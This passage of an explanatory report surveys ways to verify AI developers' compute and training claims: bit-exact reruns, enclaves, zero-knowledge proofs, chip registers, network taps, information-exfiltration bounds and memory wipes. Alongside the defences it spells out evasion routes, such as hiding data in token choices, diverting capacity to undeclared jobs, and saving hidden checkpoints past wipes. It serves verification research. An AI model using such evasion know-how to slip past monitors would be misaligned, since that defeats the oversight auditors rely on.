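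More recent systems mostly make the GPU add numbers in a fixed order, which slows it somewhat. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) measures the overhead of bit-exact training on eight H100s. *DASH* (2026) concentrates on attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the others, because its calculations are a major source of differences between training runs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports the overhead of a system that commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning and reruns samples in trusted hardware. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) compares an early set of fixed-order programs for generating text with a later version.

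| Job | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training, 7 billion weights | 1.6–8.2% more time | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning, 7 billion weights, including the records | 13.4–49.9% more time | Xia and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning, with samples rerun in trusted hardware | 11–36% overhead | *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* |
| Attention in training, standard fixed-order mode | up to 37.9% less output | *DASH* |
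| Producing text, early version | about 61.5% less output | *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* |
| Producing text, later version | about 34% less output | *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* |

For models with 7 billion weights and the same sequence length of 2,048 tokens, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues lost 1.6% and Xia and colleagues lost 49.9%. The two teams used different chips and kinds of training, but software choices probably explain much of the gap. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues picked a fast repeatable version of each operation instead of turning on the general repeatability setting in PyTorch, the standard software for training models. They lost 8.2% at 8,192 tokens, because attention takes up more of the work in longer sequences.

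The 1.6–8.2% range also covers only one way of dividing a model among chips. Frontier runs often split each layer across the chips in a server, which then add up their results after every layer. The settings that make this addition repeatable cut the connection's bandwidth by 64–89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that even the better setting could add 6–10% to the time per step. They propose a custom program, which nobody has built yet.

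Some developers accept this loss of speed anyway. According to *DASH*, repeatable training is increasingly standard in the industry because it helps engineers find out why a run went wrong. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, gives bit-identical results from end to end. A developer with such software would lose little extra speed by agreeing to reruns.

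The auditor doesn't necessarily need the same chips as the developer. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an Nvidia GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. Donaghy and colleagues rewrote the operations so that ordinary processors, Nvidia GPUs and Apple GPUs all give the same result. That meant limiting every machine to what the least capable one can do. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, for example, so the other chips have to do the same.

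### Checking a model's answers

Inference leaves no series of checkpoints, but the developer can record prompts, answers and random seeds. The auditor can then rerun a sample to check whether the declared model produced the answers. Without this check, a developer could claim that 10,000 chips spent the night serving customers with its largest model, when 5,000 of them served those customers with a compressed version and the other 5,000 trained something else.

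A language model picks each token partly at random. If the auditor reruns the declared model with the recorded seed, it should pick the same tokens, except for a few changed by rounding. *DiFR* (2025) uses this to detect a model whose weights have been compressed to 4 bits. Given 300 tokens from the honest model and 300 from the compressed one, it would rank the compressed model's output as more suspicious more than 999 times in 1,000. The method adds no overhead for the developer. If the developer also stores short fingerprints of the model's intermediate results, two tokens are enough for this accuracy. TOPLOC, an earlier method, also compares compact records of intermediate results.

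The tolerance also allows some cheating here, because an attacker can hide information in the choice between tokens that both look plausible. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) measures how much, using a separate server to recheck answers with a threshold that wrongly flags 0.01% of honest ones. Smuggling out a one-terabyte model in ordinary answers would then take an attacker more than 200 days instead of about one.

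Cankaya's method removes the tolerance without slowing the developer down. Widely used inference software already adds numbers in a fixed order in most cases, so the developer only has to record the conditions of each run. Nearly all of these stay constant, but the number of requests handled together varies, so the developer records that number for each pass through the model. Cankaya's program, which runs on ordinary processors, exactly reproduced the intermediate results that several types of Nvidia GPU computed for a model with 4 billion weights. The rounding errors serve as a fingerprint of the hardware and software that produced an answer, and can also reveal requests that the developer left out of its record.

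Cankaya estimates that, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, rechecking 3,200 exchanges of 6,000 tokens would keep about three server processors busy for a day, or at least 30 including the extra work of imitating a GPU. If 0.1% of all exchanges are false, a sample of this size has a 96% chance of containing one. However, the 3,200 exchanges come from only 50 batches. If a developer falsified whole batches, the sample would amount to only 50 independent checks, and the chance of catching the developer would fall to 5%.

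*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check answers as the model produces them. The customer encrypts the prompt in a way that still lets the provider run the model on it, and hides three test tokens with known correct outputs at random positions. Honest rounding produced a total deviation of at most 10.9, while a model given one extra training step deviated by at least 471. A provider that skips a few tokens at random can still escape detection, and encrypted inference is far slower than ordinary inference. The method also assumes that the model's weights are public, so it suits rented open models better than a frontier developer's own.

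Reinforcement learning requires checks on both training and inference. The auditor can treat the model's attempted answers as training data and rerun the updates that followed, then test whether the model at that stage would have written those answers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* describes a project that made this kind of training fully repeatable. If the model also searched the web or used other outside tools, the auditor can only replay the recorded responses, because the live ones may have changed.

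### Who should control the machine?

A rerun needs the weights, code and data that the developer wants to keep secret. Shavit proposed running it on a small cluster that both sides trust, with no network connection. The developer would load its files there, the cluster would check them against the earlier hashes, and only the result would leave. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes two ways to divide control when the sides don't trust each other's hardware.

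The auditor could bring her own machine to the developer's site. She could trust its result because she knows what it runs, while the developer would control the room and every cable that leaves it. The main risk to the developer is that its secrets could leave the site hidden in the machine's output or saved in its storage. The developer could limit the output to a few bits and insist that the storage never leaves the site. The auditor would still need seals or cameras to make sure that nobody tampers with the machine. If the developer wants to inspect the software first, that may also reveal her methods, and Shavit would prefer auditors to keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

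Alternatively, the developer's machine could rerun the segment inside an enclosure that the auditor controls. The developer doesn't have to load its secrets onto her hardware, but they are now in her building, and she could watch the machine's power use and running time for clues to the model's size without opening it. She also has to worry that the machine will repeat a stored copy of the recorded answer instead of redoing the work, since the hashes of 100,000 checkpoints take up only 3.2 megabytes. One defence is to search the machine for hidden storage and allow in only files that the developer committed to before the segment first ran, since those files can't contain its result.

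A secure enclave could run the job and release only a verdict in an agreed format, like the computing environment in the log proposal described earlier. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that the chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a fresh key each time the enclave starts and destroys the key when it stops. In principle, neither side can see inside. But whoever holds the machine could attack it in the ways described earlier, so an enclave is safest as an extra layer inside a room that both sides guard.

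The verdict itself can leak information if the auditor can ask any question. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one value from a million, such as the exact size of a layer. The two sides should therefore agree on the questions and their number in advance. They also need a procedure for failed checks, because a mismatch may come from a faulty chip. Distinguishing such faults from cheating is an open problem, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. An investigator who has to look inside the job to tell the two apart will see more than the agreed verdict. Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for the shared machine, but they would require much more computation.

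### The bill for rerunning 0.1%

Suppose an auditor wants to rerun 0.1% of a training run of 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta's training run for the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model was about this size, taking 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 H100s. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, the whole run takes 27.8 million GPU-hours and costs $56 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The sample takes 27,800 GPU-hours and costs $56,000. A shared cluster of 512 chips would finish it in a little over two days.

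Making the run repeatable would add 1.6–8.2% to its cost, or $0.9 million to $4.6 million, which is 16 to 82 times the price of rerunning the sample. The small cluster would also have to add up its results in the same order as the original 16,384 chips. Donaghy and colleagues have shown that this is possible, but only for a much smaller model whose software they designed for the purpose.

The auditor's chance of finding a false step for $56,000 depends on how often the developer saves checkpoints. If the run has 100,000 steps and she can start from any of them, she can rerun 100 steps chosen separately. If 1% of the steps are false, she has a 63% chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance, she needs to rerun about 300 steps, which costs $167,000. If the developer saves a checkpoint only every 100 steps, her $56,000 covers a single segment of 100 consecutive steps. Her chance of finding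 a false step then falls to 1% if the developer bunches the false steps together.

Saving every step takes a lot of storage. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one copy of the weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so 100,000 copies would take up 81 petabytes, and full checkpoints would take up several times more. They suggest keeping only the last 100 steps, which reduces storage for the weights to 81 terabytes. The auditor would then have to pick her random sample during the run, and compare neighbouring checkpoints for sudden jumps before the developer deletes them.

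## What can zero-knowledge proofs show at today's speeds?

A developer can produce a zero-knowledge proof on its own chips and send it to the auditor as a file, so they don't need a shared machine and the auditor never handles the weights, code or data. The auditor doesn't have to trust a chip maker either. But producing the proof takes about 40 to hundreds of thousands of times as much computing as the job itself, depending on what the developer wants to prove.

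### From a neural network to equations

The developer first commits to the weights. A plain hash isn't enough, because the developer must later prove facts about the weights without revealing them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes two common kinds of commitment: a Merkle tree over an encoded version of the weights, and a weighted sum of points on an elliptic curve.

The developer then turns each layer of the network into equations over a finite field, a set of whole numbers in which arithmetic wraps around at a large prime, as a clock wraps around at 12. Since weights are fractions, most systems first round them to whole numbers on a fixed scale. Wrapping could let a developer cheat, because if the prime were 101, a result of 106 would pass for 5. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about two billion and proves that no intermediate result is large enough to wrap.

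Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, in which every entry of the result is a sum of products. A method called sum-check lets the auditor check such a sum without computing it. Suppose the developer claims that 3 × 5 + 4 × 2 is 24, when it is really 23. The first factors, 3 and 4, are the values of the formula 3 + *x* when *x* is 0 and 1. The second factors, 5 and 2, are the values of 5 − 3*x*. Multiplying the two formulas gives

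(3 + *x*)(5 − 3*x*) = 15 − 4*x* − 3*x*²

This is 15 when *x* is 0 and 8 when *x* is 1, which add up to 23. To defend its claim of 24, the developer has to send a different formula, such as 15 − 3*x* − 3*x*², which gives 15 and 9 instead. The auditor then picks a random *x*, say 10. The false formula gives −315, but the numbers in the commitment give 13 × −25, or −325, so she rejects the claim. Two different formulas of this kind agree for at most two values of *x*. If she picks from two billion values, the lie has about a one-in-a-billion chance of passing, and real systems make that chance far smaller.

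Longer sums need several rounds. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 16,384 products takes 14 rounds. At the end, the auditor needs only one value from each committed table, and a zero-knowledge system hides even those values with random numbers.

Sum-check doesn't suit steps such as softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities. For these, the developer and auditor use a table of every allowed input and its correct output, and the developer proves that each input-output pair it used is in the table. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the auditor rebuilds the table herself, because a developer that could choose the table could substitute a different function. The proof works backwards from the model's output to its input, and the auditor checks that what it assumes about each layer's input matches what it proves about the previous layer's output. Her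 part takes less than half a second.

Soundness means a developer has a negligible chance of getting the auditor to accept a false statement. Zero knowledge means the auditor learns nothing beyond the fact that the statement is true, as in the earlier example of the coloured balls.

Proving is slow partly because AI chips are built for fast arithmetic on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas proofs use whole numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, which take up 14 gigabytes, the proving software allocates a total of about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory. The job fits on one chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

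### What can developers prove, and how fast?

An inference proof shows that a committed model produced a certain output. A fine-tuning proof covers an update to a finished model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) combines the proofs of all the updates into one file. Proofs of full training cover updates to every weight. *zkDL* (2023) presented the first such proof for deep learning, and *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports its speed. An outcome proof, like that of Liang and colleagues, shows only how well the finished model does on a test.

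| Kind of proof | System | Weights in the model | Proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* |
| Inference | Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | Solberg |
| Inference | FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 1 s for about 111 tokens | Solberg |
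| Fine-tuning | VeriLoRA (2026) | 3–13 billion | 122–249 s per step | *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* |
| Fine-tuning | VFT (2025) | not stated | 16.8–31.2 s per step | Akgül and colleagues |
| Full training | zkDL (2023) | 10 million | under 1 s per step | *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* |
| Full training | ZkAudit (2024) | 3.5 million | 328 s per step | Liang and colleagues |
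| Full training | Kaizen (2024) | 10 million | 882 s per step | Liang and colleagues |
| Outcome | zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion | 131 s for 512 tokens, main operations only | Liang and colleagues |

The teams used different hardware and network designs, so their times are only roughly comparable. The networks in the full-training rows are about a thousand times smaller than the language models in the other rows. Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition network.

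Both fine-tuning systems use LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, so the proofs cover far less than a full update of the model. Akgül and colleagues' system also proves that the run kept to agreed quotas for each source of data, and can hide which records the run used. A regulator could use the quota proof to check that no more than a tenth of the examples came from a certain source.

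Checking a proof is usually quick. It takes under 0.2 seconds for the combined proof of Akgül and colleagues and 6 milliseconds for ZkAudit. But Solberg's proofs take 19 to 56 seconds to check, and checking a VeriLoRA proof took 14–31% as long as producing it, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*.

ZkAudit comes closest to claim C, that a model came from the declared data, code and compute. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes its two stages. First, the developer commits to the dataset and the weights, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Later, an auditor can request the result of any calculation on the committed data or model, and the developer proves that the result is correct. For example, the auditor could ask how many of the virology papers on an agreed list are in the data, then repeat the check a year later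 with a longer list, without the developer having to prove the training again.

Most of these systems keep the weights secret but reveal the architecture. Proofs of training normally reveal the training procedure too, because anyone who checks the proof has to know which calculation it covers. The architecture and training procedure may be the secrets that a frontier developer's rivals want most.

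### Can a developer prove what its model answered?

Proofs of inference have improved the most. Solberg's system is 40 to 64 times faster per weight and token than zkLLM was two years earlier.

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve as open-source software. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times. ("MoE" stands for mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the model.)

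Solberg, who built a rival system, points out several limits of FlashProve. It handles 1,024 tokens at a time. By default, a proof covers only one token of the answer, showing that it was the model's top choice at that point. An optional check covers every token but applies a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't verify the random choices that models normally make between likely tokens, and an answer that someone has cut short still passes.

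Solberg's own proofs cover the whole answer, including the random choices. They cost 41 to 50 times as much as producing the answer, or about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. They are not zero-knowledge, because each proof reveals a little about the weights, and someone could reconstruct the weights after about 20,000 proofs. The system therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

Both systems prove what a whole-number version of the model does, so the developer would have to serve that version to its customers. Solberg found that one such version's top choice matched the original model's at 86% of positions. Two newer models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, a loss many developers might accept.

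Proving every answer would take far too much compute, but the developer could commit to all its answers and prove a random sample. Proving an answer takes 70 to 95 times as much compute as generating it, so proving 0.1% of them would add 7–9.5% to the compute used to serve customers. For closed models, this would be an alternative to rerunning answers on a machine that both sides guard.

### A good score doesn't show how the developer trained the model

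Liang and colleagues test the trained model, which avoids the computation needed to prove the training itself. The auditor first decides what to measure, such as how well the model predicts text. The auditor chooses the test texts only after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer can't adapt the model to them. The developer then proves the committed model's score. The same method can test whether the model refuses harmful requests, or whether it predicts a certain document unusually well, which suggests that the document was in its training data.

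The 131 seconds in the table is the sum of separate timings of the main operations for a model with 13 billion weights. Liang and colleagues ran these timings on made-up data of the right dimensions and estimated some of the times from smaller measurements. Committing to the weights would take about half an hour more, but the developer has to do that only once per model.

They call the result a proof of training, but it shows only how a committed model scores on the auditor's data. A developer that broke a limit on training compute or trained on forbidden papers could still produce a valid proof. The test can support a rule that caps a model's score on dangerous knowledge, but it can't support claim C. The auditor also has to show the developer her texts, so she needs new ones for the next model. In the Attestable Audits prototype, the enclave keeps such texts secret.

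Like zkLLM and VeriLoRA, zkLLMPoT relies on elliptic curves. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't said whether the weaknesses they announced in December 2026 affect these curves. If someone broke the curves, a developer could make one commitment match two different models and prove false scores. The weights would stay secret, because they are hidden by random numbers that no amount of computing power can remove. Sable and FlashProve use hashes instead of elliptic curves.

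### Eight years of proving

VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step of a 13-billion-weight model, so one chip would need about eight years to prove a million steps. A thousand chips proving different steps at the same time could finish in about three days. At $2 per GPU-hour, the proofs would cost about $139,000.

That sounds manageable only because each step is so small, taking about a quarter of a second on one chip without the proof. At the same ratio of 1,000 to 1, proving the training run of 4 × 10²⁵ operations from the earlier example would take 28 billion GPU-hours and cost $56 billion. The real figures would probably be higher, since full training changes every weight.

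According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. At that rate, the same run would cost $28 trillion. Baker and colleagues also expected proofs to reveal the model's architecture. Like Shavit in 2023, they judged the approach promising in principle but impractical at the frontier.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think this is accurate for existing systems, but they argue that a developer could avoid both problems by committing to its work during training and proving only a sample of it. They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training and that a first deployable version could be ready within about 36 months, by mid-2029.

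### Commit to everything, prove a sample

Before training, the developer commits to the starting weights, the dataset and a detailed specification of one training step, including the architecture and the order in which the chips add numbers. The auditor sees only a hash of the specification. The checking program is public but reads the specification inside the proof, so the auditor can know exactly what the program checks without learning the architecture. She can still work out the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

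The auditor then picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the developer proves one full training step on them. This shows that the specification describes training that works on the developer's machines.

During the run, the chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 35 gigabytes of data per step. Devices on the cables between servers also hash the traffic, which gives the auditor a record that the developer didn't write. The chips must produce exactly repeatable results, which slows training somewhat, as described in the previous section.

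The auditor chooses a secret random number before training and commits to it. She reveals it only once the developer's record is final, and uses it to select which steps, layers and individual values to check. The developer reruns those parts on ordinary chips and proves that the selected values follow from the ones it committed to.

This design covers the rounded arithmetic that the chips actually did, whereas earlier systems prove a whole-number version of the calculation. Ordinary sum-checks don't work on rounded arithmetic, because the result of a rounded sum depends on the order of the additions. For most of the large matrices, the developer instead proves that 4,605 randomly chosen entries per matrix are correct. If 1% of a matrix's entries are false, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about 1 in 10²⁰.

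Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving a full step this way would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost $14,000. By their figures, proving every entry would take the same chips about 174 years. Proving all the work therefore still seems impractical, and the proposal gives the auditor strong statistical evidence instead of a complete proof. The $14,000 estimate also assumes a step of 2,048 tokens. Frontier training steps cover millions, so a complete check of a real step could cost much more.

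The design works best for limits on total compute. Each proof includes a running count of operations and shows that the count is still below the declared limit. A developer that wanted to hide compute would have to use a bigger model, more data or more steps than it declared. A bigger model wouldn't match the specification. If the developer trained on twice as much data as it declared, half the steps would use undeclared data, and seven random checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. Extra steps would show up in the network traffic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

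This method is less good at catching one large lie. The proposal is to run 10,610 checks of various sizes over 100,000 training steps, at a total cost of $326,000. If the developer swaps in a better model once, as in the earlier example, the checks have at most a 10% chance of landing on that step, and most of them would examine only a small part of it. The auditor can't look for a sudden jump in the weights herself, because she never sees them.

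### Which of the numbers has anyone measured?

The largest part of the 2–10% is the 1.6–8.2% overhead of making training repeatable, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured only on a much smaller model. The rest is hashing, which they estimate would add 0.5–1.5% with better software than they have. They give 1.6–3.3% for a simpler version, which would bring the total to roughly 3–12%.

The proving costs are also estimates, based on an assumed speed of a million equations per second per GPU and about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition. The true number of equations could be anywhere from 50 to 150, so the costs could be up to two-thirds higher. Nobody has yet run the whole system, even on a small model.

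The first version also wouldn't cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or runs spread over several data centres, so it would leave out much of frontier training. The devices on the cables can't monitor traffic between chips inside a server. The GPUs could sign a record of that traffic, but the auditor would then again depend on the chip makers' signatures.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think none of these extensions would require a new design. The extensions are among 13 open problems they list, and three others matter most for the schedule. Two of those three are the engineering tasks of making the attention calculation repeatable with little overhead and matching the data on the network cables to the numbers inside the model.

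The third is the riskiest. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that works out how each weight should change, for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips use. Kaizen proved it for an image network, but only in whole-number arithmetic. The first target is a language model with a million weights, about 400,000 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B has. If such a proof turns out to be impossible, the whole protocol will need a new design. The 36 months are therefore better read as what could happen if the research succeeds than as a forecast.

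Chip faults, which also complicate reruns, could make honest developers fail the checks. A run of 10 million GPU-hours might contain 100 to 1,000 silent errors, so a treaty that counted every failed proof as a violation would lead to false accusations.

### A proof covers only the computation in it

Faster proofs would not help detect undeclared work, because a proof, like an attestation or a rerun, gives no evidence about the developer's other jobs. The running count in the proposed design has the same limitation, since it includes only the steps in its record.

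A proof can also show how many operations the declared calculation took, but not how many hours the chips were busy. It would still be valid if the developer had repeated the run five times, or carried it out in a data centre unknown to the auditor. The proposal includes devices on the network cables partly to connect the proof to real machines, but they can do this only for machines the auditor knows about.

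## How could anyone show that no undeclared jobs ran?

Attestations, reruns and proofs each cover one job. To show that no other significant job ran (claim D), the developer needs evidence about everything its chips did, including any undeclared chips. Researchers have proposed counting chips, recording network traffic, filling memory and measuring electricity use. Each method could still miss some hidden work.

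### The second job on the same machine

A hypervisor is software that runs several virtual machines on one server. Gloria Z points out that after one confidential virtual machine passes attestation, the hypervisor can start another that runs a different model with no monitoring. Enclaves are designed to isolate the two machines, so the first one's attestation can't reveal the second. A developer could attest enough jobs to make every chip look fully occupied and still divert part of the capacity to undeclared jobs.

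Even a small diversion can matter. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the developer diverts 1% of that capacity, the equivalent of 100 chips, the hidden job runs at 10¹⁷ operations a second:

10²⁴ operations ÷ 10¹⁷ operations a second = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

Gloria Z chose 10²⁴ because it is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose fellowship programme supported the work. The example assumes that chips run at full speed. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second used in earlier examples, the hidden job would take about 290 days. But a developer with a million chips could use 1% of them, running at full speed, to reach 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours and 10²⁶ in 116 days.

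Nobody can prove that a developer hid no compute at all, so Gloria Z treats completeness as an upper limit on the compute missing from the developer's declarations. How low the limit must be depends on the rule. In the 10,000-chip data centre, a developer that hid more than about 0.3% of its capacity for a year could run more than 10²⁴ undeclared operations.

Comparing capacity with declared use, as described earlier, gives such a limit only if the developer hasn't inflated its declared hours. Rerunning a job can show how much compute it needs, but Baker and colleagues expect some kinds of padding to be hard to detect.

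### Counting the chips

The auditor first needs to know what chips the developer has. Suppose chip makers' sales records show that they delivered 52,000 chips to the developer, which has since resold 1,400 and scrapped 600. The auditor should find 50,000. She can pick serial numbers from the records and look for those chips in the racks. She should also pick chips in the racks and look for them in the records, which may reveal chips that the developer bought second-hand or through another company.

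These checks can't find chips in an undeclared building. That would require a register that tracks every chip from the factory through each change of owner. A hidden cluster would then show up as a group of chips that their registered owners couldn't present for inspection. Ansari rated such a register near-term in the assessment described earlier, but it would work less well for chips sold before it began.

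Rented chips don't appear in the developer's inventory, so the auditor would have to ask cloud companies how many chip-hours they sold to the developer, its subsidiaries and anyone acting for it. Payment records would help find only large runs. Renting 100 chips for 116 days costs about $560,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, which would hardly stand out in the accounts of a company that spends billions on compute. A run of 10²⁶ operations on the same kind of chip would cost about $56 million. If a business partner or a friendly government lent the chips, there might be no invoice.

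A large hidden site is also easier to find than a small one. A hundred chips fit into 13 servers, which could stand in an ordinary server room. Finishing 10²⁶ operations in the same 116 days would take 10,000 chips. At an assumed 1.3 kilowatts each, they would draw 13 megawatts. The electricity company would notice that, but it might not know what the building was for.

### Hashing everything that enters and leaves

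Even with a perfect inventory of chips, the auditor has to find out what those chips were doing. One approach is to record everything that leaves the data centre over its cables and later ask the developer to explain it, since a developer gains little from a hidden job unless some result gets out.

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. Engineers can add taps to existing data centres, either at the connection to the outside world or on the links inside, according to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Stock exchanges already use taps. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* reports that the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse installed 60 devices in Frankfurt that tap, timestamp and store its traffic.

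Auditing an AI data centre is harder because the traffic contains secrets and the two sides may not trust each other's electronics. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., June 2026) proposes a gateway between a cluster of AI chips and the outside world. The gateway hashes the contents of all traffic in both directions and sends only the hashes to the auditor, while the developer keeps the original data. If the auditor later challenges a hash, the developer must load the matching data into a guarded evaluation room, where computers rerun the job as described earlier.

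The developer needs to know that the hashing device sends the auditor nothing but hashes. The device sends them over an optical fibre with a passive splitter, which gives the developer an exact copy of what the auditor receives. The developer recomputes the hashes from its own data and compares them. It also runs a small relay that sends the hashes on at fixed times, so that the device can't signal through their timing. The auditor uses another splitter to check that the relay hasn't changed the hashes. Both sides rely on the splitters, but these contain no processor. The simplest kind is made of fused glass fibres, which either side can inspect under a microscope.

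The auditor worries that the developer might hide messages in the traffic. Internet packets have header fields, such as port numbers, that software can set to almost any values. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers. If either side chose the numbers alone, it could use them to send messages, so each side first commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

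The developer would have to store a great deal of data. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a data centre sends about 200 bytes of packaging with each token of an answer. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would send out 80 gigabytes a second, or about 7 petabytes a day, before any compression. They consider the storage cost negligible compared with the cost of the data centre.

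*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* places these taps in a larger system. The evaluation room would contain at least three small clusters from different suppliers, one trusted by the developer, one by the auditor and one by a third party. A result would leave the room only if all three agreed. The auditor could also recheck old records with better software, so a cheating developer would have to guess what future software might find. Cankaya, who wrote the overview, expects political acceptance to depend on the system costing less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

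### How much output can no declared job explain?

The auditor can't expect the declared jobs to account for all the traffic. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, sets a limit on how much can go unexplained.

The developer isolates its computers so that all their traffic passes through a checkpoint the auditor controls. The checkpoint records commitments to the encrypted inputs and outputs. The auditor occasionally picks a recorded output at random, and the developer must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts this output well. It can do this with one of the guarded reruns described earlier or with a zero-knowledge proof.

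The argument depends on what a prediction rules out. If a permitted model, given the recorded prompt and random seed, was certain to produce the word "Paris", then "Paris" can't carry a message from a hidden job, because it would have appeared anyway. Only the unpredictable part of the output has room for one. Information theory measures that room in bits. If the permitted computation gave a token a probability *p*, the token can carry

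log₂(1/*p*) bits

of unexplained information. That is 1 bit at a probability of one half, and about 0.001 bits at 99.9%. If the auditor checks nothing, each token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 can carry 17 bits. Based on *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that rerunning answers with the recorded seed reduces this to about 0.1 bits. The room in an answer of 1,000 tokens then falls from 17,000 bits to about 100.

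The auditor multiplies the room per token by the number of tokens. For the cluster of 200,000 GPUs, this gives 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The earlier estimate of more than 200 days comes from the same method applied to far less traffic. Both figures assume that the attacker controls every answer. If reruns matched the original exactly, as in the systems described earlier, the limit would approach zero. Cankaya and colleagues expect other hiding places to carry far less data. Apparent hardware failures, for example, would carry roughly a kilobit a day.

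A kilobit a day is too little to smuggle out a model but enough to report which of two training methods worked better. The results of a month of hidden experiments might fit in one sentence. A hidden model could also do research inside the data centre and send out only its conclusions. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that auditors also need to measure what the chips are doing. The method therefore works much better against hidden training of models meant for use elsewhere than against hidden capabilities R&D.

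It also assumes that data can leave only through the cables. The developer controls the building and could try to send data out by radio or over the power lines, so the auditor would also need physical inspections and sensors. The gateway doesn't limit hidden messages coming in, because customers' prompts can contain anything.

Taps on the cables between the chips would give more direct evidence, because chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly. They send far more data to each other than to the outside world. For inference, the system overview suggests monitoring a boundary around each group of a few hundred chips, so that most of the traffic stays inside it. For training, the boundary might have to enclose the whole cluster. Otherwise the auditor would have to tap the internal network, probably recording only random samples.

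### Leaving no memory free

A training run has to keep its weights and other working data somewhere. An auditor could interrupt hidden runs by making the developer erase all its memory from time to time, but she needs proof that it has done so.

In a memory wipe, the auditor has the machine fill all its memory with random-looking data that software can't compress. She then requests small pieces from random places and times the responses. If the machine has kept part of its memory for something else, some of the data must be missing. Suppose a chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and the developer keeps back 5. Each request then has a 1 in 16 chance of being for a missing piece, and there is a 96% chance that at least one of 50 requests will be.

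Timing matters because the machine could fetch a missing piece from somewhere else. According to the system overview, ordinary server memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server's memory takes one or two microseconds and a very fast solid-state drive takes at least three. The auditor's clock has to be accurate enough to tell these delays apart, or someone has to disconnect the machine from the others first. The random data must also be slow to recreate, or the machine could store only the formula and calculate each piece on request.

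Erasing the working memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes, and erasing their drives takes hours. A 30-minute wipe once a week would take up only 0.3% of the machines' time. But if the auditor skips the drives, the developer can save a hidden run's progress there and resume it afterwards.

The developer could also save its progress outside the data centre. At 40 megabits a second, the 200,000-GPU cluster could send out 3 terabytes of hidden data in a week, enough for a full checkpoint of the 100-billion-weight model described earlier. Because nothing limits hidden messages going in, the developer could reload the checkpoint after the wipe. Weekly wipes would work much better if exact reruns reduced the unexplained output to a hundredth of that rate, or about 30 gigabytes a week.

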